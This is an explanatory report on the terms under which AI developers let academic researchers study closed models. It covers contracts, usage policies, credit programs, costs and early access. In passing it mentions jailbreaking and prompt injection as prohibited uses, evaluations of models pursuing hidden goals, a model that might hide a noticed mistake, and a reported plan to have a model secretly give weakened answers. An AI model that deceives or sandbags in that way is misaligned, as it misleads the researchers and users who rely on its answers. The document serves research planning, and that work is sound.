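# The terms on which AI developers let academic researchers study their models

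## What does a researcher agree to when studying a developer's model?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but most leading AI models are closed. The developer keeps a closed model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers. Academic researchers who study a closed model are therefore usually the developer's customers. Companies such as Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, set the conditions in published contracts and policies, and sometimes in agreements with individual research groups. These conditions cover who gets access and at what price, which experiments a researcher may run, when the developer may close an account, and whether it may read a paper before publication.

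Researchers usually reach a closed model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its answers. Every prompt arrives on the developer's machines under a key that identifies the account. The developer can store the exchange, filter it, slow the account down or stop accepting the key. A researcher who loses access keeps only the saved transcripts. Buying access through a cloud platform changes this only partly. Amazon and Google sell Claude on their platforms, and under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic by default has no access to those customers' prompts or outputs. However, the cloud company's own policies also apply, and the default ends for any model that Anthropic designates as "covered".

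### One study, from account to paper

Suppose a university group wants to test whether a closed model changes its stated values under pressure. The researchers write 50 questions, such as whether the model would mislead a user to spare their feelings, and record its first answers. They push back in eight ways, from polite disagreement to a long, insistent argument, and ask again. Because answers vary from run to run, the researchers repeat each combination of question and pushback 25 times, which makes 10,000 conversations.

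To study Claude, a research group first creates an account on the Console, the website where customers generate API keys and set up billing. Anthropic requires no contact beforehand, and nobody at the company reads the research question. The account comes with a contract, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?*. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract takes effect on electronic consent or first use, whichever comes first, and only someone with legal authority to bind an organization may accept it on the organization's behalf. A doctoral student usually lacks that authority. A student who accepts as an individual is personally bound by the contract, including a duty to defend Anthropic and cover judgments against it if a third party sues over the student's prompts or over use that breaks the company's policies. The contract's cap on damages does not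 apply to that duty.

The developer also limits the design of the experiment through its usage policy, a list of forbidden and restricted uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits a prompt, paying or not. Arguing with the model about honesty is unlikely to break the policy, but pressing it until it writes harmful material may count as jailbreaking, which is prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization.

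Those safeguards, which consist of the model's training, filters and monitoring, also affect the data. A filter may block some of the 10,000 conversations midway. The group has to separate these from conversations in which the model itself refused, since only the refusals are evidence about the model's values. Anthropic does not treat a block as proof of a violation, but if it suspects one, it may warn the researchers, throttle or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access. It can also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and what they use the service for.

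Researchers also have only limited confidentiality from the developer. Anthropic may not train its models on what API customers submit, but for "covered" models it may retain prompts and outputs and review them for safety, even where it had earlier agreed to keep nothing. This poses little problem for the values study, which contains no personal data. But a group that had promised its ethics committee that no copies of its interview transcripts would remain could break that promise by feeding them into such a model.

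Under Anthropic's commercial terms, researchers own the model's outputs and can submit a paper without asking the company. The terms give Anthropic no right of prepublication review, which would let it read, correct, redact or block findings before they appear. Researchers may still need their account after submitting, because peer reviewers often want further experiments months after the first run. Anthropic may end the contract on 30 days' notice, even if the customer has not breached it.

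### Which rules prevail, and how they change

A researcher agrees to several documents at once. The terms of service are the general contract that every customer accepts, and they incorporate the usage policy, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of contract. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products. Program terms bind only the members of one access program. A few customers have also negotiated their own agreements.

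When two documents conflict, the more specific one generally takes priority. Anthropic's service-specific terms override its main contract for the services they cover. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives first priority to the order form (the document that records a particular purchase, which both sides may sign), then to the service-specific terms, the main agreement, and finally the company's policies. The 2026 text for US government buyers keeps the same order. Although the usage policies rank low, the main agreement forbids use that violates them, so a research group would need permission in a document that ranks above the main agreement to override a ban.

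A university cannot write that permission into its own paperwork. OpenAI treats any terms in a customer's purchase order as void, so an academic freedom clause there would have no effect. Anthropic recognizes individual changes to its commercial terms only if they are in writing and signed by both parties, so an informal email from an employee does not amend them. Such an email might still count as the "prior authorization" that Anthropic's usage policy requires for jailbreaking, since the policy does not say what form authorization must take. A careful group would get written authorization that describes the experiment.

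The developer can change most of these documents while a study is under way. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them or gives notice, or immediately if they are due to a change in the law, and they do not apply retroactively. The contract defines its terms as including the usage policy, which suggests that the same 30 days apply to changes in that policy. Anthropic also promises to email customers when it updates the main documents. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised 30 days' notice only for updates that, "in its sole judgment", materially affected the customer. Other updates took effect when posted, and continued use counted as acceptance.

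OpenAI regularly changes its terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in online terms, recorded that OpenAI revised its main agreement on December 1, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026. A group that began collecting data that autumn and finished in the spring would have worked under two versions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which prevail over the main agreement, changed again on November 13, 2026. The model can change as well. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers could terminate the contract if OpenAI notified them of a material loss of functionality, but that does little to help a researcher who needs the old model to finish an experiment.

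Negotiation can produce much firmer terms. In the version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, material updates take effect only when both parties sign them, disputes over a suspension go through the government's contract-dispute procedures, and the customer does not have to indemnify OpenAI. A university department has less purchasing power than a government and less support from procurement law, but the government version shows that the standard clauses are commercial choices and that the service can run without them.

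Researchers first have to find the rules. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025 for their large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Anthropic's terms were the most extensive and among the easier ones to find. For Google's Gemini, the team found one set of terms for the Gemini API, another for Google's APIs in general and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and could not easily tell which applied. The team read documents but did not interview affected researchers, so the study supports the claim that the rules are scattered and often vague, but can't be used to estimate how many projects have suffered as a result.

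### Five routes to a model

The values group got access as ordinary paying customers. A researcher who does this can use the developer's public models immediately and doesn't need anyone to approve the research question, but must pay full price and accept the developer's monitoring and usage policy.

The other routes are researcher access programs, in which a developer gives selected outsiders something that ordinary customers lack, and similar schemes open to a wider public. The most common benefit is API credits, a prepaid allowance for API use. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for work on its public models, and Anthropic has run a comparable program for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). To get credits, researchers must tell the developer their research question. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers check whether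 a proposal fits the program's "objectives and research priorities". The credits stay with the account and institution named in the application, so a researcher who changes universities has to apply again. Grantees must still follow the usage policy, and OpenAI's grantees are also bound by its *Service credit terms*.

Pre-release access lets researchers examine a model before the public has it, when a finding could still influence the release, but their access is less secure. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers who wanted to test o3-mini and other forthcoming models, limited use to safety research. OpenAI could review prompts and answers to enforce the terms and could withdraw features without warning. The terms also banned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A values study might qualify as safety research, but the researchers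 would have to plan for losing access partway through.

A verification program gives vetted users a model with loosened safeguards for a stated purpose. Anthropic names two, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Security researchers and biologists must pass an eligibility check and accept any additional program terms, and those admitted encounter fewer blocks on legitimate work. Anthropic may suspend, modify or end the program or an individual's place in it, with whatever notice those terms provide, if any. Neither program fits the values group, which studies the model's conduct rather than a hazardous field of knowledge.

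The fifth route is a negotiated collaboration on usage data. A developer holds records of how people use its model, which outsiders can't see through the API. A researcher who obtains this data can study real conversations instead of staged ones, but depends on the company to select and release them. Anthropic's public list of legal documents includes no standard terms for this kind of work, so each agreement sets its own conditions. The ordinary confidentiality clause would be a poor starting point because it lets a customer share Anthropic's confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it, which rules out publishing it in a journal. The researcher would have to negotiate the right to publish before the work begins.

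### Using a model and studying one

Much academic work with AI uses the model as a tool, as when a biologist asks Claude to analyze sequencing data to learn about cells. The values group asks Claude questions to learn about Claude itself. Both may hold the same kind of account under the same contract, but the usage policy affects them differently. The biologist wants the model to work as the developer intended, while a researcher who studies the model often has to look for the conditions under which it fails. Red teaming, for example, means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave.

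The rules can also restrict researchers who use models as tools. Davidson and colleagues point to Anthropic's ban on systems that infer people's emotions, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban could apply to a sociologist who uses a model to label the mood of social media posts. Most researchers who use models as tools, though, study subjects that the restrictions don't cover.

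The largest academic offers serve these users. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted one-year seats on Claude subscriptions for scientists around the world. The company's AI for Science program gives free API credits to researchers who apply AI to scientific problems, especially in biology and the life sciences. Under the program's terms, Anthropic chooses recipients at its "sole discretion". Offers for research on the models themselves, such as OpenAI's credit grants, are smaller. Counting all academic access together therefore overstates the support for outside scrutiny of AI. A subscription seat would be of little use to the values group, which needs the API for its 10,000 conversations. The group would have to pay the bill or put its question to the developer in a grant application.

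## What do the credit and early-access programs offer, and on what conditions?

The bill depends mainly on the model and the length of the conversations. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge about five times as much for tokens the model produces as for tokens it receives.

In the simplest design, each conversation is one question and one answer. Suppose the researchers write 20 scenarios, word each in 10 ways and collect 50 answers to every wording, which again makes 10,000 conversations. If each conversation uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the study uses 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the researchers pay $100 for input and $250 for output, or $350 in total for one model.

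Anthropic charges 20% less for the newer Opus 5.5, which lowers the study's bill to $280. Anthropic's stronger model costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in TrustList's software directory, lists the same prices for the model OpenAI released in November 2026 for demanding work. The study costs $560 on either model.

Long conversations cost far more, because the researchers' program has to resend the whole transcript with every new message. If messages and answers are each 500 tokens long, the first request contains 500 tokens, the second 1,500 and the third 2,500, so a conversation of *n* exchanges uses 500 × *n*² input tokens in total. Twenty exchanges use 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, which costs $2 on Astra.

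| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 10,000 short conversations | 10,000 conversations of 20 exchanges | What $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $350 | $12,500 | 28,600 short or 800 long |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $280 | $10,000 | 35,700 short or 1,000 long |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $560 | $20,000 | 17,900 short or 500 long |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $560 | $20,000 | 17,900 short or 500 long |

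Discounts can reduce these totals. OpenAI can store the earlier part of a conversation and charge $0.40 per million tokens to reuse it. Including the $10 per million that it charges to store new text, a 20-exchange conversation on Astra would cost about 67 cents instead of $2. OpenAI also halves its prices for requests submitted in batches. Batching suits the short study but not the long one, because researchers can't send each new message until they have the previous answer.

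Astra always generates intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before it answers, and OpenAI bills this text as output. If these tokens averaged 3,000 per question, the short study would cost $1,760 instead of $560. OpenAI also adds a surcharge to requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, so giving Astra a 300,000-token collection of files costs $4.80 each time, before any charge for output.

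### Applying for credits

A full $1,000 grant from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program would cover the short study on Astra at list price, with $440 left over, but only a twentieth of the long one. Even with stored text billed at the lower price, the grant would cover about 1,500 long conversations, or seven or eight for each combination of scenario and wording instead of 50. The credits also work only on OpenAI's models, so a group that wants to compare Astra with Claude needs other funding for the Claude half.

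Anthropic's AI for Science program offers much larger grants, but for scientific projects that use Claude. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes the Gemini Academic Program, which supports research both on models and with them.

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic AI for Science | Google Gemini Academic Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | Up to $50,000 per project | Not stated |
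| Duration | 12 months, no extension | 6 months (set when the ceiling was $20,000) | Not stated |
| Who may apply | Researchers at universities and other research organizations; nonprofits that do research | Any researcher, except residents of excluded countries | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions |
| Topics | Responsible deployment, risks, effects on society | High-impact science | Evaluations, scientific discovery, robotics and interaction, agents, multimodal work; others welcome |
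| Review | March, June, September, December | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| Models | Public only | Public only; Opus-class for biology and chemistry | Gemini models through the API |
| Obligations beyond the usual policies | None listed on the program page | Surveys, interviews, publicity | None listed on the program page |
| Rejected applicants | Email after the review | No individual reply | Not stated |

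OpenAI reviews applications quarterly and expects successful applicants to receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends. A researcher who applies in early April would wait for the June review and might not start the experiment until late July or August. The credits expire after a year. A group that needs more must apply again and describe its progress. Even if it received the maximum at all four reviews, it would get $4,000 a year, well short of the long study's list price.

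A grantee may also have trouble using the credits quickly enough, because OpenAI limits how many requests an account can send in a given time. The owner of a new free-tier account must register a payment card before asking for a higher limit. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card but deducts usage from the credits. For a study with thousands of conversations, the higher rate limits Google offers with its credits could be worth as much as the credits.

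OpenAI says it particularly wants to fund early-career researchers and people with limited financial and institutional resources. Reviewers also check that the applicant and the institution are genuine, to prevent fraud. These criteria suit a doctoral student with a small, well-defined experiment, if it fits the company's areas of interest.

OpenAI has two different lists of those areas online. The one on its grants portal covers alignment, fairness and representation, societal impact, interdisciplinary research, interpretability, misuse and robustness. Interpretability means working out how a model produces its answers, and robustness concerns whether it behaves reliably when, for instance, a user rephrases a question or makes typing errors. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* omits interpretability, robustness and interdisciplinary research, and adds human-AI interaction, economic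 impacts, multimodal measurements, and how well models transfer what they have learned to new tasks.

The lists differ even under shared headings. Under alignment, OpenAI asks on the portal how researchers can tell what objective, if any, a model is pursuing. On the application page, it asks only how to bring an AI's objectives closer to human preferences. A study of whether a model gives up its stated values under pressure fits the portal's question better. It could still qualify under the application page's list, and on the portal OpenAI invites proposals on other questions, but OpenAI doesn't say on either page how much weight reviewers give to a match. Both lists include misuse and red teaming, although grantees get no exemption from the usage policy.

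Anthropic's closest equivalent is the External Researcher Access Program. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes its purpose as lowering "the barrier to entry". The program does not include access to unreleased models. The current size of the grants is unclear, so a researcher should ask Anthropic before budgeting for them.

In an early version of the scheme, Anthropic asked alignment researchers to email their institution and role, two or three sentences about their plan, and links to their most relevant alignment research. It also asked for their LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles, if they had them, and promised to get in touch within a few business days. This was a very light application, though newcomers would find it harder than established researchers to provide earlier alignment work.

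### The larger grants for science

In July 2026, Anthropic still gave successful applicants to AI for Science up to $20,000 over six months, or about $3,300 a month. OpenAI's maximum works out to $83 a month over 12 months. In August, Anthropic raised its ceiling to $50,000 per project and opened the program to more scientific fields, including compute-heavy mathematics research.

Anthropic's help page lists computer science among the supported fields, so a study of Claude's behavior might qualify. However, reviewers judge technical feasibility by the value of the model "as applied to your use case", which fits research that uses Claude better than research that studies it. They also consider the team's track record in its subject and in AI, and the project's potential impact, and they screen proposals for biological risks. The page answers a question from would-be red teamers, which suggests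 that Anthropic expects some of them to apply.

Under the program's official rules, a team that receives $50,000 must take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic conducts with its own tools. Anthropic may keep and analyze the interview transcripts and publish anonymized, aggregated findings, so the grantees are also subjects of its research. The rules set no limit on the number or length of the interviews.

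Grantees also let Anthropic use their names, biographies, photographs and voices in advertising, worldwide and permanently, except where the law forbids it. They must give this permission for their whole team, and Anthropic may ask them to sign a separate release within 14 days or forfeit the credits. A biologist may not mind, or may even welcome the exposure, but a researcher who publishes critical findings about Claude might reasonably object to appearing in Anthropic's promotional material. None of these duties gives the company control over the content of a paper.

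Grantees get little security in return. Anthropic may cancel, suspend or change the program, and grantees give up any claim arising from such a decision. Anthropic's total liability for other claims is limited to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less. A laboratory that hired an assistant because of a $50,000 award would bear nearly all the loss if Anthropic withdrew the credits. Researchers must also confirm that they have obtained any consent their university requires, so the university may want to read the rules before they apply.

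Google likewise says it grants and removes API access and credits at its own discretion. The Gemini program's first listed interest is evaluations and benchmarks, in areas that include factuality and safety, so academics who want to test Gemini have a clear reason to apply. But Google doesn't publish the grant amount, so they can't tell in advance whether a grant would cover their experiment.

Google also gives researchers credits for its cloud computing service. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, puts the maximum at $5,000 for faculty and postdoctoral researchers, who may receive one award, and at $1,000 a year for PhD students. According to Google's *Application guidelines*, applicants submit a proposal and a cost estimate and usually get a decision within six to eight weeks. The credits can pay for specialized processors, on which researchers can run an open-weight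 model themselves. This may be better value than credits for a closed model when the research is about language models in general, but an open-weight model doesn't help a group studying Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT in particular.

### Testing a model before release

Credit programs cover models that any customer can already buy. In December 2024, by contrast, OpenAI publicly invited safety and security researchers to apply to try its next frontier models, in a call titled *Early access for safety testing*. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, three weeks after the date on the accompanying terms.

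The call invited researchers to build evaluations of capabilities with serious safety or security implications, or to develop controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause significant harm without added safeguards. OpenAI's examples included tests of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals, and a benchmark of how readily AI agents carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI presented the program as an addition to its own testing and to its work with government institutes and outside testers.

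Participants accepted a single page of terms, in addition to OpenAI's general business terms. OpenAI limited them to safety research but did not define it. A test of whether the model could help with a cyberattack clearly qualified, but a study of its political opinions might not have. OpenAI also told participants not to share their access with anyone, so a co-author outside the program could presumably analyze saved answers but could not send new prompts through a colleague's account.

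At the time, OpenAI classed the service as a beta, "subject to change, interruption, and cancellation". An unannounced change to the model could harm a study as much as a loss of access. If OpenAI updated the model after a group had collected half of its 10,000 answers, the two halves would come from different versions of the model, and the group might not know.

OpenAI's few prohibitions were broad. Besides banning distillation, it forbade researchers to extract its technology, to infringe other people's intellectual property or privacy, or to "use outputs to train a model". Read literally, the last ban covers any model, even the simple classifiers that researchers often train to separate refusals from other replies when they have thousands of answers. The ban on extraction also seems to rule out security research on whether outsiders can reconstruct parts of a model by querying it.

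OpenAI's early-access program did not require participants to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any feedback they gave without restriction. The additional terms did not require them to report results, keep information confidential, delay publication or show OpenAI a draft. Researchers still had to check the general business terms before assuming they could publish everything. Neither the call nor the terms promised free use, so participants could not count on early access to reduce their bill.

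OpenAI does not appear to have repeated this open call for its later models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes assessments by outside experts whom the company invites. Anthropic reserves access to unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", according to its AI for Science help page. An academic with no existing relationship to either company can apply by form for credits to use a public model, but there seems to be no comparable form for a forthcoming one. Before release, access therefore depends more on whom the developer chooses as partners.

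### Support for using models and for studying them

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to the company's frontier models through 2027, beginning with 10,000 in the summer of 2026. Participants must work at selected universities with high research activity, and each may invite up to four colleagues, who count toward the total. They get ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, higher usage limits, training and support. The listed benefits do not include API credits.

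The program is part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to support outside scientific research, which also covers projects with research institutions and national laboratories. That sum would pay for 250,000 grants of $1,000, which shows how small the individual grants are. The comparison doesn't show how OpenAI divides its budget, because the company publishes no total for the Researcher Access Program. A free subscription also probably costs OpenAI well below the retail price.

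The two OpenAI programs also differ in the topics they allow. When it announced the free subscriptions, OpenAI described its strategy as "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". Applicants for the subscriptions have to describe their research and how they intend to use the tools, but they can work on any problem in the sciences, mathematics or engineering. Research proposed for the $1,000 to study the models has to fit the company's research priorities.

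Anthropic's free seats for scientists have similar limits. The *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers up to 25 seats each to laboratories in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields. The list does not name social scientists, who do much of the research on how AI affects people. The offer excludes the API. After the first year, Anthropic charges the current price unless the laboratory cancels. Anthropic may also end the offer for a group that goes 90 days without using Claude, and requests that Claude's systems refuse do not count as use.

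Alongside its verification program for cybersecurity, OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams that find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That equals 10,000 grants at the Researcher Access Program's maximum. The work has public value, but the teams study other people's software rather than the behavior of OpenAI's models.

Larger sums for safety research are available outside the credit programs. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £27 million led by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI has no influence over which projects are selected. A grant of this size could easily pay for the long study at full price, but the fund's topics include complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, and much of that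 work does not involve testing any company's model.

Fellowships pay for researchers' time as well as their experiments. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, API credits and mentoring from OpenAI's staff, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. In return, OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

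Anthropic's fellows program provides funding and mentors for research on some of the company's "highest priority" safety questions. It has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it, which suggests that the results usually reach the public. For a young researcher, the program is far more valuable than $1,000 in credits. But fellows work on an agenda that Anthropic has helped to set, whereas researchers with small credit grants choose their own questions and design their studies without the company's staff.

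## Which experiments on model behavior do the usage policies restrict?

OpenAI and Anthropic hold researchers who receive grants to the same usage policies as paying customers. Anthropic makes no general exception for academic research, so its policy can forbid an experiment that a university ethics committee has approved. It does make narrower exceptions, for example for clearly disclosed parody and for security tests that a system's owner has authorized. It may also adapt the restrictions in contracts with governments.

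Researchers therefore have to check their designs against each clause, and the clauses are new. Anthropic's current text took effect on November 12, 2026 (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026), and OpenAI's latest changes followed on November 20 (*November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026).

### Bypassing safeguards

Anthropic forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" restrictions in its products without prior authorization. Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model reads). Because the bypass must be intentional, the rule doesn't cover a researcher whose ordinary question happens to draw out a dangerous answer, but it does cover a study of how often safeguards fail, since those researchers set out to make them fail. The clause includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", so an attempt probably counts even if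 the model refuses.

Anthropic does not define a harmful output in this clause. The best guide is the rest of the policy, which bans malware, weapons designs, harassment and similar material. The values study includes no requests for such material.

Google, xAI and DeepSeek have related rules. Davidson and colleagues found that all five sets of terms they compared prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. They concluded that independent research on how easily users can breach guardrails would be prohibited, "red-teaming or not". This overstates Anthropic's restriction, since Anthropic can authorize such work, but a group whose request for permission goes unanswered is still effectively banned from doing it.

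### Training on outputs and building competing models

Anthropic also requires prior authorization to "use outputs to train an AI model". The clause has no exception for small models, noncommercial work or classifiers, so it raises the same problem for refusal classifiers as OpenAI's early-access terms. A group can avoid the problem by labeling every answer by hand or prompting an existing model to sort the answers, since neither involves training.

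OpenAI's restriction is narrower. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI barred customers from using outputs to develop models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", except for a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) contain an early form of that exception, which let customers build models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". A refusal classifier fits that description well. In its November 2026 summary, OpenAI says the restriction applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. Under that wording, the new model's purpose matters as well as how researchers trained it.

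Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover researchers who use Claude through a subscription, also prohibit building competing products. The terms transfer Anthropic's rights in the outputs to the user "subject to your compliance with our Terms", so a researcher who breaks them may have a weaker claim to the transcripts.

Anthropic has also limited competing development through the model itself. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company planned to secretly limit how much Claude Fable 5 would help people develop other frontier language models, but made the restrictions visible after AI researchers objected. Hidden restrictions could have misled even people with no competing product. For example, a group measuring how well Claude writes training code would have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best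 the model could do. Visible restrictions at least let the group exclude the affected answers.

### Reverse engineering and hidden reasoning

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade customers to reverse engineer "any aspect of the Services". Almost all research on a closed model involves inferring something about the system from its answers, so a very broad reading would rule out the whole field. OpenAI's 2023 terms suggest a narrower meaning, because they listed decompiling, "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover source code or underlying components. A study of how often a model flatters its users describes the model's behavior without copying or exposing any of its parts.

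It is harder to tell whether the policies restrict experiments on hidden reasoning. A developer may show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning tokens, or none of them. Researchers want the full text because it could reveal, for example, that a model noticed a mistake and decided not to mention it. Anthropic's clause on bypassing safeguards doesn't mention reasoning, but a developer could treat hiding it as a restriction built into the product, and the reasoning itself as an underlying component. Prompting a model to print hidden reasoning without permission is therefore risky. Researchers can avoid that risk by analyzing reasoning that the developer chooses to display, or by using an open-weight model, which lets them see all of its reasoning.

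### Using several accounts

Some experiments need many accounts. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health information to different people. The researchers built simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive attitudes into conversations of several turns. The API was a poor substitute for the public website, because an account's history, memory and cookies might affect only the consumer product. But terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing in the browser. The paper reports these obstacles rather than measured differences between users, so it doesn't show whether the advice varies.

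Anthropic bans multiple accounts only when their purpose is to avoid detection, get around product guardrails or send similar inputs that otherwise break the policy. A team that opens 12 accounts by hand, one for each simulated patient, could argue that it has none of these purposes. That argument is weaker if the team disguises its automated browser as a person to get past bot detection. Anthropic also forbids automated account creation for any purpose.

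### Harmful and deceptive content

Most of the content rules concern harm to people. Anthropic forbids users to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm", and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. It also forbids creating misleading information about a person or group, a rule that could cover text nobody outside the laboratory reads. Researchers can reduce the risk of breaking it by using invented people and companies.

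The policies restrict experiments on human participants more clearly. Psychologists sometimes let participants believe they are talking to a person and explain the deception afterward. Anthropic forbids fake personas meant to convince people that they are talking to a human, and it requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI in the interface or at the start of each session. Its exception for "clearly disclosed" fiction would not obviously cover a deception explained only afterward. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* more generally prohibited using its services "to manipulate or deceive people".

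Davidson and colleagues describe Google's rules as "broad, vague, and light touch", and report that its terms at that time banned claiming that AI-generated content was made by a human. They found no specific clause on bullying, self-harm or similar content in xAI's terms, but such content was not necessarily permitted, because xAI's general rules on illegal activity and platform abuse still applied.

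Audits for bias face fewer restrictions. A researcher might ask Claude to rank 1,000 invented job applicants who differ only in their names. Anthropic treats hiring as a high-risk area, where a qualified person must review recommendations and the people affected must know that AI was involved. These requirements don't apply to internal research that doesn't deliver the final recommendation, and an audit with invented applicants involves no real applicants to notify.

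### Cruelty toward the model

Since November 12, Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The ban is only for "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News, 2026). It exempts "model testing and research", according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). A researcher may therefore insult Claude for 50 turns to learn whether its answers get worse, or put it under stress to look for signs of something like distress.

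However, the exemption for research is in Anthropic's announcement, not in the policy that the contract incorporates. Only the word "needless" in the policy protects an experiment. That should be enough for a well-designed study, but it gives researchers a reason to use no more hostile conversations than they need, since 10,000 are harder to defend if 500 would answer the question.

Anthropic must also be able to tell that an experiment has a purpose. A script that sends Claude abuse for hours looks much the same whether a psychologist wrote it for a study or a customer wrote it out of boredom. Researchers could explain the study in the prompt, but then the model would know it was being tested and might behave differently. It is safer to write to Anthropic before starting and keep the reply.

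Goa describes the main means of enforcement as a feature that lets Claude end a conversation after its refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed. Anthropic introduced it for two models in August 2025 and has published no figures on how often Claude uses it. Where the feature is active, it can bias a study of hostility. If Claude ended 30% of the most hostile conversations before turn 20 but none of the mild ones, researchers would be comparing all the mild conversations with only the hostile ones that Claude had not ended. They should report the endings as a result instead of discarding those transcripts.

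### The gray areas in November 2025, and what has changed

Davidson and colleagues listed each clause of Anthropic's terms in a table, looked for equivalents in the other four providers' terms, and added clauses that Anthropic's lacked. They grouped the clauses into 15 categories, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, and considered what each meant for general users and researchers.

This method finds differences in coverage well but measures strictness poorly, because a broad sentence in one company's terms may forbid as much as ten specific clauses in another's. All 15 categories concern what users do with a model rather than how they treat it, so Anthropic's cruelty clause would have needed its own category.

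The team found gray areas in three fields:

- **Security research.** OpenAI barred national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", but the team found no link to a way of requesting approval. A project with military funding might therefore have to avoid OpenAI's models. OpenAI also barred predictions of whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", which could affect research on online signs of violent extremism.
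- **Computational social science.** OpenAI forbade classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, and Anthropic restricted systems that infer emotions. Researchers in this field routinely do both.
- **Psychology.** Bans on impersonation and manipulative techniques conflict with studies that use deception, persuasion or invented personas.

Most of these problems affect researchers who use a model to study people. They matter less to someone who studies the model itself, unless the experiment involves human participants. Some clauses are also narrower than they first appear. OpenAI's ban on crime prediction is limited by the word "solely", and Anthropic now states that its surveillance rules, including the one on emotions, do not prohibit "aggregated or anonymized analysis", provided the analysis does not serve a prohibited purpose. That probably helps a sociologist who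 measures the mood of 100,000 anonymous posts.

Davidson's team collected the version of Anthropic's policy announced in *Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2025), which took effect on September 15, 2025. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the replacement has 15 sections of universal prohibitions instead of 14 and drops a ban on personalized vote or campaign targeting. Political scientists can therefore study tailored messages more easily, provided the messages are not false. Anthropic also now acts if it suspects a violation, whereas before it acted if it learned of one, which makes borderline experiments riskier.

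Anthropic now also explicitly forbids users to plant content that disguises its origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for answers. The ban covers, for example, an experiment in which a group uses Claude to build 20 fake news sites on the public web to test whether chatbots repeat their claims. The group could run the experiment on a closed collection of pages instead, which would also avoid misleading the public.

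The clause on manipulative products has changed only slightly, and the ban on emotion recognition still has the wording that Davidson's team quoted. Anthropic has added a specific ban on sexual images made without consent, which the team had found missing. OpenAI has moved its national security principles and their approval requirements, which also cover law enforcement, into its usage policies, where the requirements are easier to find.

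### Five experiments

The table applies the two companies' clauses to common experimental designs. The verdicts are interpretations of the published wording, not decisions by the companies.

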